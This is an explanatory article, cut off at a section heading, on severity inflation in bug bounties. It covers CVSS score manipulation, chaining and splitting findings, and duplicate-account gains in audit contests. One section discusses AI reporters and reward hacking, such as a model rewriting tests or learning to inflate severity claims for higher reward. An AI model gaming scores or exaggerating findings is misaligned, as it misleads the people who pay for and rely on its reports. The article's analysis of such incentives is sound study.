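# Severity Inflation in Bug Bounties and in AI Systems Paid to Report Flaws

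## What is a severity tier, and how does it set a reporter's pay?

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find security flaws in an organisation's software and report them privately. Programmes usually sort each accepted flaw into one of a few ordered classes, called severity tiers, and pay more for higher tiers. The tiers are most often low, medium, high and critical. The payout rubric is the published set of rules for setting the payment based on a flaw's tier, its uniqueness and the proof behind it.

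A reporter, meaning whoever submits the finding, therefore gains from a higher tier. One possible result is severity inflation, which means presenting a real flaw as more serious than the evidence supports, intentionally or not. The reporter may be a person, a person working with AI, or an AI reporter, which is an AI system that finds the flaw and writes the whole report, including the claimed severity. A judge decides whether the report is valid and which tier it belongs in. The judge may be a triager (who sorts incoming reports first), a maintainer of the software, a contest judge or a grading model.

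### From discovery to appeal

Suppose someone finds that a web shop will show any customer's invoices to a visitor who changes one number in the address bar. They write a report with a proof of concept (code or steps that reproduce the flaw and show its effect) and submit it through a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for other organisations. HackerOne (2025) advises reporters to set the severity of each report themselves, so the person whose pay depends on the tier is the first to choose it.

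The report then goes through triage. If the customer has bought HackerOne's triage service, the platform's analysts try to reproduce the flaw, and HackerOne uses an AI assistant for the early screening. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that passes this check goes to the customer's security team, which reviews the severity and can still change both the tier and the outcome.

GitLab, which makes a software development platform, publishes its internal procedure for setting severity tiers and bounties. In GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, an engineer on rotation calculates a severity score, sets the tier and suggests a bounty. Colleagues then vote, with one approval needed for a low or medium award and two for a high or critical one. The engineers also watch the unsorted queue for reports marked high or critical, check whether the mark is right, and deal with the genuine ones at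 once. An inflated severity claim can therefore get a report looked at sooner, even if it doesn't increase the bounty.

For flaws rated medium or higher, GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage and the rest once it ships a fix. Its instructions allow for cases where an engineer pays the first part and later finds the tier too high. The open-source project curl, whose data transfer software runs inside billions of devices, had stricter bounty rules. Reporters received nothing until the project had fixed the flaw and announced it publicly. Its security team set the tier, and an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, set the amount and paid it.

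A reporter who disagrees with the tier can sometimes appeal, though curl allowed no appeals. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, reporters can request mediation if they have a positive track record on the platform and their report closed less than three months ago. HackerOne emails the programme, asks it to try to settle the matter within three business days, and escalates the case if it thinks that is warranted. HackerOne can also pay a discretionary correction from its own fund, but it describes no power to impose a tier on a customer. If mediators at the European platform Intigriti side with the reporter and the company doesn't offer an appropriate sum within 30 days, Intigriti itself pays up to €100 for a low-severity report and up to €750 for a critical one, which is small compared with the bounties in dispute.

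HackerOne told TechTarget in about 2022 that it had ruled for the reporter in 74% of valid mediation requests. HackerOne decides which requests are valid, and its definition of success also covers late payments and broken promises about the bounty table, so the figure doesn't measure how often programmes set tiers too low.

### Computed scores and judged tiers

Judges commonly reach a tier in one of two ways, the first of which is to compute it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) produces a score from 0 to 10 from a fixed set of answers about attack conditions and impact, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much the attack damages secrecy, integrity or availability. Each tier corresponds to a range of scores.

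Even with a formula, someone must decide what to score. By default, Intigriti scores the attack that its triagers can reproduce from the report, but a company may choose to score the type of flaw instead. Suppose a reporter finds a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, then extends it into a takeover of that user's account. The default method scores the account takeover, while scoring by type counts only the script injection. The two methods can therefore put the same report in different tiers even if nobody exaggerated.

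The alternative is a judged tier, where a programme writes definitions and a person applies them. Code4rena, which runs contests for auditing code that often controls digital money, rates a finding high if an attacker can steal or compromise assets, either directly or through a valid path that doesn't rely on "hand-wavy hypotheticals". A medium finding doesn't put assets at direct risk but could impair the system's function or leak value under stated assumptions. Code4rena classes lesser findings as quality assurance. If a finding doesn't fit neatly into any of these, the judge decides, and the reporter must prove the claim, with stronger proof needed for more valuable claims.

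The curl project's bounty rules used to base severity on CVSS. The project now rejects CVSS as broken, and its security team chooses among four tiers after weighing all the circumstances. The team says that choosing among four is hard enough. Many programmes combine a formula with judgement. In its *Detailed Platform Standards*, HackerOne tells programmes to start from a system such as CVSS and then adjust for the actual effect on the business. For example, a flaw that exposes several users' passport numbers should count as critical even if the formula gives a lower rating. Computed scores are easier to compare than judged tiers and look more objective, but a person or model still has to supply every input.

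### What each tier pays

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, published the project's first payout table in *curl + hackerone = TRUE* (Stenberg, 2019) when the bounty opened. The amounts were maximums, and they were modest because the money came from donations. They rose once the Internet Bug Bounty took over. *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg's review of the first five and a half years, put typical awards at roughly $500, $2,500 and almost $5,000 for the lower three tiers. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported a figure of up to $10,000 for the critical tier, from a talk Stenberg gave shortly after curl closed the bounty. The table lists these amounts beside those that GitLab (2019) announced for its own programme. All the amounts are historical.

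| Tier | curl, April 2019 (maximum) | curl, later years (approximate) | GitLab, November 2019 | CVSS range at GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | 0.1–3.9 |
| Medium | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | 4.0–6.9 |
| High | $1,500 | almost $5,000 | $10,000 | 7.0–8.9 |
| Critical | $2,000 | up to $10,000 | $20,000 | 9.0–10.0 |

In 2019 curl paid four times as much for a critical flaw as for a low one. Later it paid up to twenty times as much, the same ratio as GitLab. In the GitLab column, raising a score from 6.9 to 7.0 added $7,000 to the reporter's pay, but raising it further to 8.9 added nothing. A reporter who wants more money therefore has most to gain from arguing for higher scores on flaws just under a boundary.

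The top reward can affect how reporters label bugs even if nobody ever collects it. Over those first five and a half years, curl confirmed 73 vulnerabilities, three of them high and none critical, and the average payment was $1,220. Yet Stenberg said in his talk that the dream of $10,000 explained why "every report is labeled critical". He was speaking loosely and gave no count, so this is a maintainer's impression of reporters' motives.

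### Four reports that look alike

By about October 2024, curl had received 477 reports. Of these, 15.4% described real vulnerabilities, 19.4% described real bugs that were not security problems, and 65.3% described neither. These reports can look much the same before anyone has investigated them. A judge has to tell apart four kinds of report that may all be labeled "critical".

A fabricated report describes a flaw that does not exist. In May 2025 curl received one about an attack on its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but Brockmeier relates that the session was fake and the function named in the report did not exist in curl's code. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it. A nonexistent flaw has no true tier to exaggerate, so fabrication falls outside severity inflation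 as defined above, although the same bounty may motivate both.

An inflated report describes a real flaw as more severe than the reporter has grounds to believe. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) complained of reporters who twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability and then argue for it at length. He said he had begun to feel that these reporters were acting in bad faith, and he complained separately about worthless AI-written submissions.

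His caution is reasonable, because an honest misjudgement can also produce a gap between the claimed and final tier, so the gap alone cannot reveal intent. Stenberg described it as normal for a researcher to rate a flaw several degrees worse than the curl team does, and said that the team sometimes imposes a tier against the researcher's will. Someone who has spent weeks on a flaw may know little about how rarely people use the feature that contains it. If reporters submit only the findings that look serious to them, they will also submit flaws they happen to have overrated more often than flaws they have underrated, so claimed tiers will be too high on average even when no reporter tends to overrate. The judge's tier is open to question too, since in many programmes the judge works for the organisation that pays. This was less of a concern at curl, because the project received 20% of the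 Internet Bug Bounty's money for each bounty paid and so had no financial reason to rate flaws down.

The remaining look-alike is a real bug that falls outside the programme's definition of security. The examples curl gives include small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can trigger, and flaws in experimental features that are off by default. A reporter may describe such a bug accurately and still be paid nothing. The programme can change its definition. Stenberg has written that curl is gradually raising the requirements for a low rating, so that more far-fetched problems now count as plain bugs.

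HackerOne adds seven points to a reporter's reputation when a programme fixes the flaw and closes the report as resolved. It deducts five for a report with no valid issue and ten for spam, and doesn't change the score for a report closed as informative. Stenberg mentions reporters who argue for "informative" to avoid the penalty. The score depends on whether the flaw is valid, so a real flaw reported as critical and downgraded to low can still close as resolved, and HackerOne's list of outcomes includes no deduction for the downgrade.

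Automated judges have trouble even with the coarser question of whether a report is valid. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports and used GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to classify them as valid or invalid. On the test portion, it recognised 91% of the valid reports but only about 28% of those that human reviewers had rejected as invalid. The model was given only text, although some reports relied on screenshots, and it could not run a proof of concept. The "invalid" category also included both fabrications and real but unimportant findings. Inflated reports of real flaws would have counted as valid, so the experiment does not show how well a model can spot them.

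### Reward hacks, and three senses of "paid"

Developers train and test AI models with automatic scores, which can be flawed. A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high training or test score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model scored on whether a program passes its tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Developers want to find these flaws and might pay for reports of them by tier, as a bounty programme does. But a payout rubric is also a score, so an AI reporter that raised its reward by exaggerating would itself be committing a reward hack.

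Whether that could happen depends on what it means to "pay" an AI reporter, since people use the word for quite different arrangements. In the most familiar one, a human operator runs the model and keeps the bounty. The model gains nothing, and any exaggeration may come from the operator's instructions. Stenberg remarked that a model will make a finding sound horrible if a person asks it to.

The word can also refer to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If a vulnerability report's score rises with its tier, and the judge sometimes accepts an inflated tier, training will reinforce whatever wording led to the higher score. This can happen even if the model has no desire for money. The habit could also persist after training, when an operator who only wants an accurate report uses the model.

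Finally, a developer might promise something to a model already in use in return for its reports, as some recent proposals suggest. This payment does not adjust the model, so it can affect the reports only if the model considers the offer when deciding what to write. That depends on whether the model values what is offered and believes the developer will deliver.

Paying AI systems by severity tier is appealing because it rewards something a judge can check. A model that reports a flaw in a test can supply the steps to exploit it, and the judge can run them and watch the score rise while the task stays undone. If a model instead confesses to holding back effort or having aims it was not supposed to have, there may be nothing to run, and a developer who pays for such confessions will get more of them whether or not they are true. Even for a flaw in a test, reproducing it establishes only that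 it exists and what it did on that occasion. The tier also depends on how often the flaw would matter and how much damage it would cause, and the judge still relies partly on the reporter's account for both.

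## How can one finding be made to look worse than it is?

The severity tier a reporter claims depends on what they write about the attacker, the conditions for the attack and the damage it does. They can overstate any of these even if the proof of concept works exactly as described.

### Six moves on a real flaw

Some of the examples below come from a list of nine inflation patterns that a bug hunter published in April 2026 after reviewing corrections to their own reports. Because the list covers only one person's mistakes, it illustrates the patterns but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

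A reporter can assume a stronger attacker than the situation warrants. Suppose a report shows that someone who can already write files into a user's download folder can tamper with a file that curl saves there. The damage may be real, but the attacker could have done most of it without curl. The curl disclosure policy excludes such cases, as well as attacks that begin by tricking a user into running a specially written command, since the same attacker could just as well have the user erase the disk.

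Another way to exaggerate a finding is to leave out a precondition. The bug hunter called one flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything, but the attack worked only when the application was already in a particular state. A tester can easily make this omission innocently, because their own machine may be in that state every time they try the attack.

In the same report, the hunter called the flaw remote code execution, which means an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine over a network. But the attacker needed local access to the machine. "Remote" sounds more impressive, and judges treat the two very differently.

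A reporter may also present something the proof of concept added as part of the flaw. In the hunter's example, a flaw lets an attacker run code inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. The tester adds a step that reads files, then lists "reads any file" as an effect of the flaw itself. Whether this counts as inflation depends partly on the programme, since a working extension of the flaw can legitimately raise the severity tier under Intigriti's default method.

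Claims of untested impact are harder to defend. A reporter might prove that an attacker can read one customer record, then add that the attacker could alter or delete the entire database. The CVSS instructions, reproduced in *CVE-2020-1733* from the vulnerability catalogue CVE Find, tell analysts to "constrain impacts to a reasonable, final outcome". Intigriti gives the example of a tester who spots a script-injection flaw in an administrator panel's code but has no administrator account to test it with. Its triagers mark that report "undecided" and leave the decision for later.

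Finally, a reporter can assign one flaw several categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. A report might label a single script-injection flaw as database injection, XML injection and request forgery as well. The extra labels don't enter the CVSS formula, so they can affect only the reader's impression. This differs from splitting, where the reporter files parts of one finding separately to collect several payments.

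The other items on the hunter's list are about how a report is written and evidenced. They include recalling evidence from memory and letting a language model draft the evidence section. The hunter says they would have flagged these faults in anyone else's report but missed them in their own while absorbed in the bug. They later sent the programme a toned-down version, and it closed the report as having no security impact. The hunter blames the original framing, though the programme might have made the same decision anyway.

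### From 7.0 to 9.8 in three answers

Several of these tactics raise a finding's CVSS score. Suppose an ordinary user logged in to a shared server can run its backup program, swap a file at exactly the right instant and gain full control of the machine.

CVSS version 3.1 rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four cover how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be (attack vector, AV), whether success depends on conditions outside their control (attack complexity, AC), what access they need beforehand (privileges required, PR) and whether another person must take part (user interaction, UI). Three cover the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope, covers whether the damage spreads past the flawed component's security boundary, which it doesn't in this example.

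Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue of published flaws, sets out how to combine the weights in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. If the scope is unchanged, the equations are:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

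Full control of the machine rates as high, worth 0.56, on all three damage questions. Impact is therefore 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The attack is local (0.55), depends on difficult timing (0.44), needs low privileges (0.62) and requires no action by another user (0.85), which makes exploitability 1.05. The sum is 6.92, which the formula rounds up to 7.0. Ordinary rounding would have given 6.9, a medium rating.

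Now suppose the reporter changes three answers and leaves the damage alone.

| Answer changed | Weight | Exploitability | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (local, difficult, low privileges) | – | 1.05 | 7.0 | High |
| Attack vector: local to network | 0.55 to 0.85 | 1.62 | 7.5 | High |
| Attack complexity: high to low | 0.44 to 0.77 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Privileges required: low to none | 0.62 to 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |

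A reporter can find an excuse for each change that raises the severity rating. They can call the attack remote because users log in to the server over a network, even though only someone already on the machine can exploit the flaw. They can call it easy because their script succeeds every time, even though the script may make thousands of attempts before one works. Intigriti's standards list repeated attempts to win a race condition as a sign of high complexity.

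A reporter may be right to answer "no privileges" for a bug that requires an account. Intigriti doesn't count an account as a privilege if anybody can open one on the server without approval. The same answer could therefore be correct on one programme and an exaggeration on another.

For this flaw, the reporter needs all three changes to reach critical. Any two give a score between 8.1 and 8.8. At GitLab's 2019 rates, the first two changes in the table would have added nothing to the bounty, and the third would have added $10,000. But a flaw that really is remote and easy to exploit, and needs only an ordinary account, starts at 8.8, so its reporter has to change only one answer to reach critical.

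Claiming untested damage can raise the score even further. If winning the race revealed only a limited amount of restricted information and did no other harm, the original flaw would score 2.5, which is rated low. Claiming total loss on all three damage questions would raise it to 7.0, a bigger jump than the one from 7.0 to 9.8.

### How far honest raters disagree

Competent people often give different answers when scoring the same flaw, so a judge can't readily treat an unusually high answer as a warning sign. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who had scored flaws with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers took the correct answers from the official CVSS guidance and examples. The participants were unpaid, and no bounty depended on their answers.

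The table shows how many chose the official answer on the two questions about attack vector and user interaction.

| Flaw | Question | Official answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image opened in Google Chrome | Attack vector | Network | about 70% |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | about 60% |
| Interception of a banking app's traffic | Attack vector | Network | about 60% |
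| Script injection through a link the victim clicks | User interaction | Required | 76% |
| Script injection stored on a page the victim visits | User interaction | Required | 58% |

Raters can reasonably disagree, as they did in the Acrobat case. The PDF arrives over the internet, but the flaw is in the program that opens it on the victim's computer. Some raters judged by how the file arrived and others by where the flaw was.

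Participants were even more evenly split on scope. For every flaw where the researchers examined scope, about 60% said it was unchanged and 40% said it had changed, regardless of which answer was right. One participant compared asking ten people about it to tossing ten coins. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 if scope is marked unchanged, which is the official answer, and 9.6 if it is marked changed, which raises the flaw's rating to critical.

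Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated before. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of them changed the severity tier of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 landed in a different tier, 27 higher and 24 lower, so the raters were inconsistent but hardly leaned in either direction.

Participants' years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on their accuracy, but those who said they used the official documents during assessments were more accurate. About 30% had never consulted the documents. One participant chose "physical" as the attack vector because it produced the low score they thought the flaw deserved, and a reporter who wants a high score can work backwards in the same way.

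These figures probably overstate disagreement on an ordinary flaw, because the researchers chose questions that experts had called contentious. The participants also had less information than someone scoring a flaw at work. But the researchers did not analyse agreement on the damage questions, which can change the score most, because those depended too heavily on context. Participants complained of missing context for these questions 67 times, far more often than for any other.

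Publicly catalogued flaws carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which authorised bodies such as software vendors, open-source projects and bounty platforms can issue. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares the published scores of 44,180 CVEs that both NVD and the issuing body had scored. For 73% of the issuing bodies, the typical CVE differed from NVD's version on at least one answer. In the data used for the statistical analysis, about 61% of the paired scores differed.

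Some organisations also rate seemingly identical flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with identical wording, weakness type and affected product. Microsoft's CVSS answers differed within 75 of those groups, and NVD's within 62. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, since Microsoft may have known details that its standard wording left out. The researchers also heard of cases where two organisations were right to disagree. For instance, a Linux distribution that turns on an extra layer of protection by default can fairly rate a flaw lower than the project that wrote the code.

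Bounty platforms were more likely than other issuing bodies to differ from NVD in rating damage to integrity and availability, with odds about 2.2 and 5.3 times as high, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reporters may stress certain impacts to strengthen their claim to a reward. This is conjecture, because the odds measure how often the ratings differed, not which were higher. The researchers also found no significant shift in the platforms' total scores, and their data covered only four platforms.

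### Why disagreement gives cover

A reporter can usually exaggerate severity using only answers that some honest professionals would give. If 40% of experienced raters say that the scope has changed, a judge can't infer bad faith when a reporter says the same. The judge can still overrule the answer, but the reporter has reasonable grounds for appeal.

Choosing the more severe answer to every doubtful question is stronger evidence of inflation than choosing it once. Suppose a flaw raises three doubtful questions, and 40% of honest raters would choose the more severe answer to each. If those choices were independent, only about 6% of honest raters would choose the more severe answer all three times, while a reporter aiming for the top tier would always do so. In practice the honest share would probably be larger, because someone who thinks a flaw is serious is likely to favor the more severe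 answer throughout.

A longer record helps for the same reason. The repeat ratings in the survey went up about as often as down, so a reporter whose claims nearly always come out too high isn't just scoring at random. That doesn't prove intent, because honest overrating or selective submission could produce the same record. A judge who sees only one report has even less evidence, and it is safest to correct the answers without guessing at the motive.

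### A 9.8 without a paid reporter

A score can be far too high even if nobody stands to gain. In July 2019 Jason Lee reported a bug through HackerOne in the curl option that sets how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplies the number of seconds by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result is too large to store, it wraps round to a small number, so a user who asked for a wait of more than 500 million years would see curl retry almost at once.

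The curl team told Lee that this was a bug but not a security problem. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the team fixed it within two days and released the fix that September.

Four years later, on 22 August 2023, an anonymous person made the old bug public as CVE-2020-19909. The curl team learned of it three days later from an email to the project's mailing list. Stenberg found that NVD had scored it 9.8. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), he complained that nobody at NVD could have looked at the code, even though the entry linked to his fix. NVD had described an easy network attack that needed no privileges or help from the victim and caused total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. These are the same answers as in the last row of the backup-program example.

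Stenberg asked MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, to reject the entry. MITRE refused but marked it as disputed. Its team argued that the overflow was a real weakness and could cause a denial of service, because curl might retry much more often than the user had asked.

NVD was more flexible. It replied within days that it had scored the flaw with very little information, and that its policy in such cases is to assume the worst. It then proposed a score of 3.3, based on a local attacker who needs low privileges and can cause only a limited loss of availability. Most of the drop came from correcting the answers about damage, which alone lowers the score from 9.8 to 5.3. Making the attack local lowers it to 4.0, and requiring low privileges lowers it to 3.3.

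Stenberg welcomed the lower score but still denied that the bug was a security problem, and curl lists it as not a vulnerability. People who thought it deserved a score disagreed on the number. One reader of Stenberg's post calculated 2.4, and another reported that Amazon rated it 4.0 for its version of Linux.

The curl case shows that a judge who assumes the worst wherever information is missing can produce the same score as a reporter who uses every method of exaggeration at once. It isn't evidence that bounties cause exaggeration, because the 9.8 came from a database and no reporter's bounty depended on it. The anonymous filer's motive is unknown, and the curl project says it can't tell whether the cause was incompetence or malice.

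Such a policy would be risky in a bounty programme, because a reporter could gain by leaving out details that limit an attack. Code4rena instead requires reporters to prove their claims, so a gap in the evidence counts against the higher tier.

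## When are several flaws paid as one, and one flaw as several?

A reporter can also raise their pay without changing any CVSS answers, by changing how many flaws they claim to have found. They can chain several flaws into one attack that has more impact than any of the flaws alone, or split one flaw into several paid reports. Chaining is often legitimate, and some splitting is honest, because two people can read the same code and count a different number of flaws.

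### When the attack is worse than its parts

Suppose a file-sharing site shows any private file to a visitor who knows the file's identifier, a random string of 16 characters. An attacker can't easily guess the string, so HackerOne tells programmes to mark the attack complexity as high by default. If the attacker needs no account and can read files but not change them, the flaw scores 5.9, a medium rating. Now suppose another page on the site leaks the identifiers. If the report demonstrates a reliable way to obtain them, HackerOne accepts low attack complexity, and the score rises to 7.5, a high rating. At GitLab's 2019 rates, the bounty would go from $3,000 to $10,000. The leak might have earned little on its own, but a reporter who demonstrates both flaws together has shown the programme a more dangerous attack.

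HackerOne's general rule is that a programme should pay for a chain of flaws according to its overall impact, even if one of them was already known or out of scope. In its example, one flaw is an open redirect, a link on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address an attacker picks. A second flaw lets the attacker make the site's server send requests, but it may be exploitable only with the help of the redirect. HackerOne says the programme should base the bounty on what the second flaw can do with that help.

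Apple (2025) doubled its top award to $2 million for chains of flaws that match the most sophisticated spyware. Apple says spyware makers typically join many flaws to cross one security boundary after another, so it pays for the outcome a reporter demonstrates, whatever the route. Parts that the reporter can't link earn proportionally less. In Apple's browser, for example, a reporter can earn up to $300,000 for running code inside the web page's sandbox and then escaping it, and is eligible for $1 million if the attack goes on to run unsigned code with whatever permissions the attacker chooses.

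The gap is even wider for Google's Chrome browser. According to SecurityWeek, Google now pays a base reward of $500 for a memory-safety bug, multiplies it if an attacker can reach and exploit the bug, and pays up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain.

### Missing links and double payment

With so much money at stake, a reporter who has found a minor flaw has a reason to describe a chain they never built. They may write that the flaw "could lead to" full control when that would require a second flaw nobody has found. Or they may report two real flaws without showing that the first gives an attacker what the second requires.

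Programmes can reject a finding that depends on a missing step, or pay less for it. Sherlock runs audit contests and bounties for code that handles digital money, and its *Criteria for Issue Validity* rules out findings that depend on a future integration the project hasn't mentioned. Google's *Lateral Escalation*, written when its social network Google+ still existed, usually lowered a flaw by one or two tiers if it needed another flaw to work. A script injection in Gmail that worked only with another one in Google+ was worth $1,337. If someone found the Google+ flaw as well, Google paid $3,133.70 for it and added a $5,000 chain bonus, for a total of about $9,470.

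Apple now asks for more direct proof. It builds markers called Target Flags into its operating systems, and the flag a reporter captures shows what level of control they reached, such as running code. Apple can check the flag automatically, so the reporter's description of the chain matters less.

A reporter may also seek payment for both the individual flaws and the chain that combines them. When one report contains several new flaws, GitLab scores each separately for the public record but bases the bounty on a single score for the combined attack. If a later chain reuses a flaw that GitLab has already disclosed, only the new flaws count towards the bounty. Google's old scheme paid for both the individual flaws and the chain, but allowed each flaw in only one chain. Otherwise, a reporter could have combined one useful flaw with every other flaw they found and collected the bonus each time.

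High rewards for chains also give reporters a reason to hold back bugs they have already found while they look for the rest of the chain, which leaves users exposed for longer. HackerOne forbids holding bugs back, and asks programmes to watch for separate reports that together form a serious chain so that they can pay a bonus. Chrome lets reporters submit the bug first and a working exploit later, normally within six weeks. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, only the first report with enough detail to act on can earn a reward, so reporters who file early are also less likely to lose the reward to someone else.

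A contest for Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain, had stricter rules. *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* barred reporters from chaining unrelated findings and said judges would treat each one individually. Every submission also needed a proof of concept from the start. A critical finding earned 30 points and a high one 10, so three high findings earned as much as one critical. But the total prize pot was $500,000 if the most severe valid finding was high and $2 million if it was critical. Accepting a doubtful chain of three high findings as critical could therefore have quadrupled the pot.

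The drawback of this rule is that real attackers can combine unrelated flaws. The rules also didn't define "unrelated", so the judges had to decide when two findings belonged together.

### One flaw, many reports

The most obvious way to split a flaw is by endpoint, meaning an address where a site or application accepts requests. If fifty endpoints call the same faulty function, a reporter can file fifty reports. They can also split the flaw by impact, filing one report about stolen data and another about altered data when both come from the same mistake.

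Programmes usually decide whether reports describe one flaw or several by looking for the root cause, the single defect whose repair would stop all the attacks described. Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treats findings as duplicates if fixing the root cause "in a reasonable manner" would make them unexploitable. Intigriti suggests asking whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. Two endpoints that need separate fixes count as two findings.

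Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a guide from another bounty platform, applies this test to 15 script-injection reports on different pages. The pages share three vulnerable parameters (named inputs in the web address). If each parameter has its own function that handles it on every page, three repairs are enough and the programme owes three bounties. If the site prints the whole address on every page, one repair removes all 15 flaws and the programme owes one bounty.

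When grouped reports describe different impacts, Code4rena scores the whole group at the highest and most irreversible one. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for WordPress plugins, makes one payment when a missing permission check also allows request forgery, even if the two get separate CVEs. GitLab pays a later reporter who demonstrates a higher impact the difference between the two awards. At its 2019 rates, someone who showed that a flaw rated medium was really high would get $7,000, in addition to the $3,000 already paid to the first reporter. The total is what one complete report would have earned, so a reporter with two accounts gains nothing by reporting the milder impact first.

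Paying for the highest impact can encourage severity inflation, though. Code4rena expects a full-credit report to demonstrate the maximum achievable impact, and a judge can cut the credit for a report that doesn't to as little as a quarter of the normal amount. A cautious reporter can lose money by claiming too little. Sherlock gives every duplicate report the highest severity anyone in the group found, as long as that duplicate identifies the root cause, a valid attack path and at least a medium impact. This protects cautious reporters, but it can reward them for damage they never noticed.

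An attack's maximum impact is harder to measure when the attack can be repeated. A critic of the Fusaka rules argued in the forum post *Ethereum Sherlock 2M USD competition rules* that someone who could penalise 1% of the network's validators could repeat the attack 33 times and reach roughly the threshold for high severity. Sherlock's general contest rules count a tiny loss of funds as a total loss if an attacker can repeat it indefinitely, but they normally count only one occurrence of an attack that freezes a service for less than a week.

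Code4rena requires each person to put all their low-severity findings in one report, so reporters can't be paid for each finding separately. Only the best three such reports in a contest earn money, and they share a capped pool. This gives reporters more reason to rate a low finding as medium, because a medium finding gets its own report and its own payment. Judges can lower a reporter's grade for overstating a finding this way.

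### What chains and splits earn

Code4rena pays for high and medium findings from a fixed pool. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formulas for each report's shares, where *n* is the number of reports in the duplicate group:

- High = 10 × 0.85^(n−1) / n
- Medium = 3 × 0.85^(n−1) / n

The table shows what one reporter would hold, before bonuses, if nobody else found the same flaws.

| How the judge treats the findings | Shares |
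|---|---|
| Three separate medium findings | 9 |
| The same three as one high chain | 10 |
| The three parts and the chain, all paid | 19 |
| One high finding accepted as three | 30 |
| The same three reports grouped by root cause | 10 |

In this pool, a medium finding earns 3 shares and a high finding earns 10. Combining three medium findings into one high chain therefore adds only one share. Combining two adds four shares and combining four loses two, so a reporter with several solid medium findings has little reason to stretch them into a high one. The temptation is greater with low findings, which earn no shares on their own but could earn 10 as a high chain.

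A reporter can earn much more by splitting one high-severity finding into three. Suppose the pool is $100,000 and other people's findings hold 90 shares. An honest reporter submits the finding once, receives 10 shares and collects $10,000. If the judge accepts the same finding as three, the reporter holds 30 of 120 shares and collects $25,000. The extra $15,000 comes from the other reporters, whereas in an ordinary bounty the programme would have to pay it. Those reporters therefore have a reason to object, and Code4rena gives certified participants and the sponsor 48 hours after the preliminary judging to raise concerns such as missed duplicates.

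The same formula gives reporters a financial reason to argue that their reports aren't duplicates. In Code4rena's sample payout, the only reporter to find one high-severity flaw receives $4,798.84, while an ordinary full-credit report of another high-severity flaw, found in 19 reports, earns $17.05.

### Why duplicate accounts usually lose

A reporter could also file the same finding from several accounts (a Sybil attack). Code4rena counts repeated reports from one account as a single report, so the attacker has to pose as different people. Dividing the shares by *n* alone would leave the group's total unchanged, and every extra copy would increase the attacker's part. The factor of 0.85 limits this gain by shrinking the total with each copy.

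Code4rena also increases the shares of the report it selects for publication by 30%, so a sole reporter of a high-severity finding holds 13 shares. If the same person files three copies from separate accounts, the group's total before the bonus falls to 7.225 shares, or about 2.41 per copy. The bonus on the selected copy adds 0.72, so the three accounts together hold 7.95 shares, 39% less than one honest report would earn.

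*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) showed that duplicate accounts can become profitable when someone else has also found the flaw. The last column of the table applies Code4rena's formula to a high-severity finding that one honest rival has also reported.

| Copies filed by one person | Nobody else found it, with bonus | One rival found it, before bonuses |
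|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.00 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 9.78 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 7.95 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 6.60 | 4.18 |

A second copy raises the attacker's holding by 13% and cuts the rival's by 43%. But the attacker usually has to guess whether a rival exists. If there is at most one rival, and ignoring bonuses, the attacker must be about 73% sure that the rival exists before submitting a second copy earns more on average. Including the 30% bonus raises that threshold to about 89%, if the judge picks the report to publish at random.

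Code4rena lowered its factor from 0.9 to 0.85, which nearly halved the attacker's largest possible gain. Drastic Watermelon says Sherlock and another platform, Cantina, still used 0.9 in 2025. Judging reports while a contest is running makes the attack easier, because a reporter can file once, learn that others have found the same flaw, and then add copies. The attacker must still make each report read as though a different person wrote it and, on some platforms, get past identity and tax checks.

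Ordinary bounties can avoid the problem by paying only for the first report. According to Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, later duplicates earn nothing in its bounties, so a second account can't profit from a plain copy.

### One careless pattern in many places

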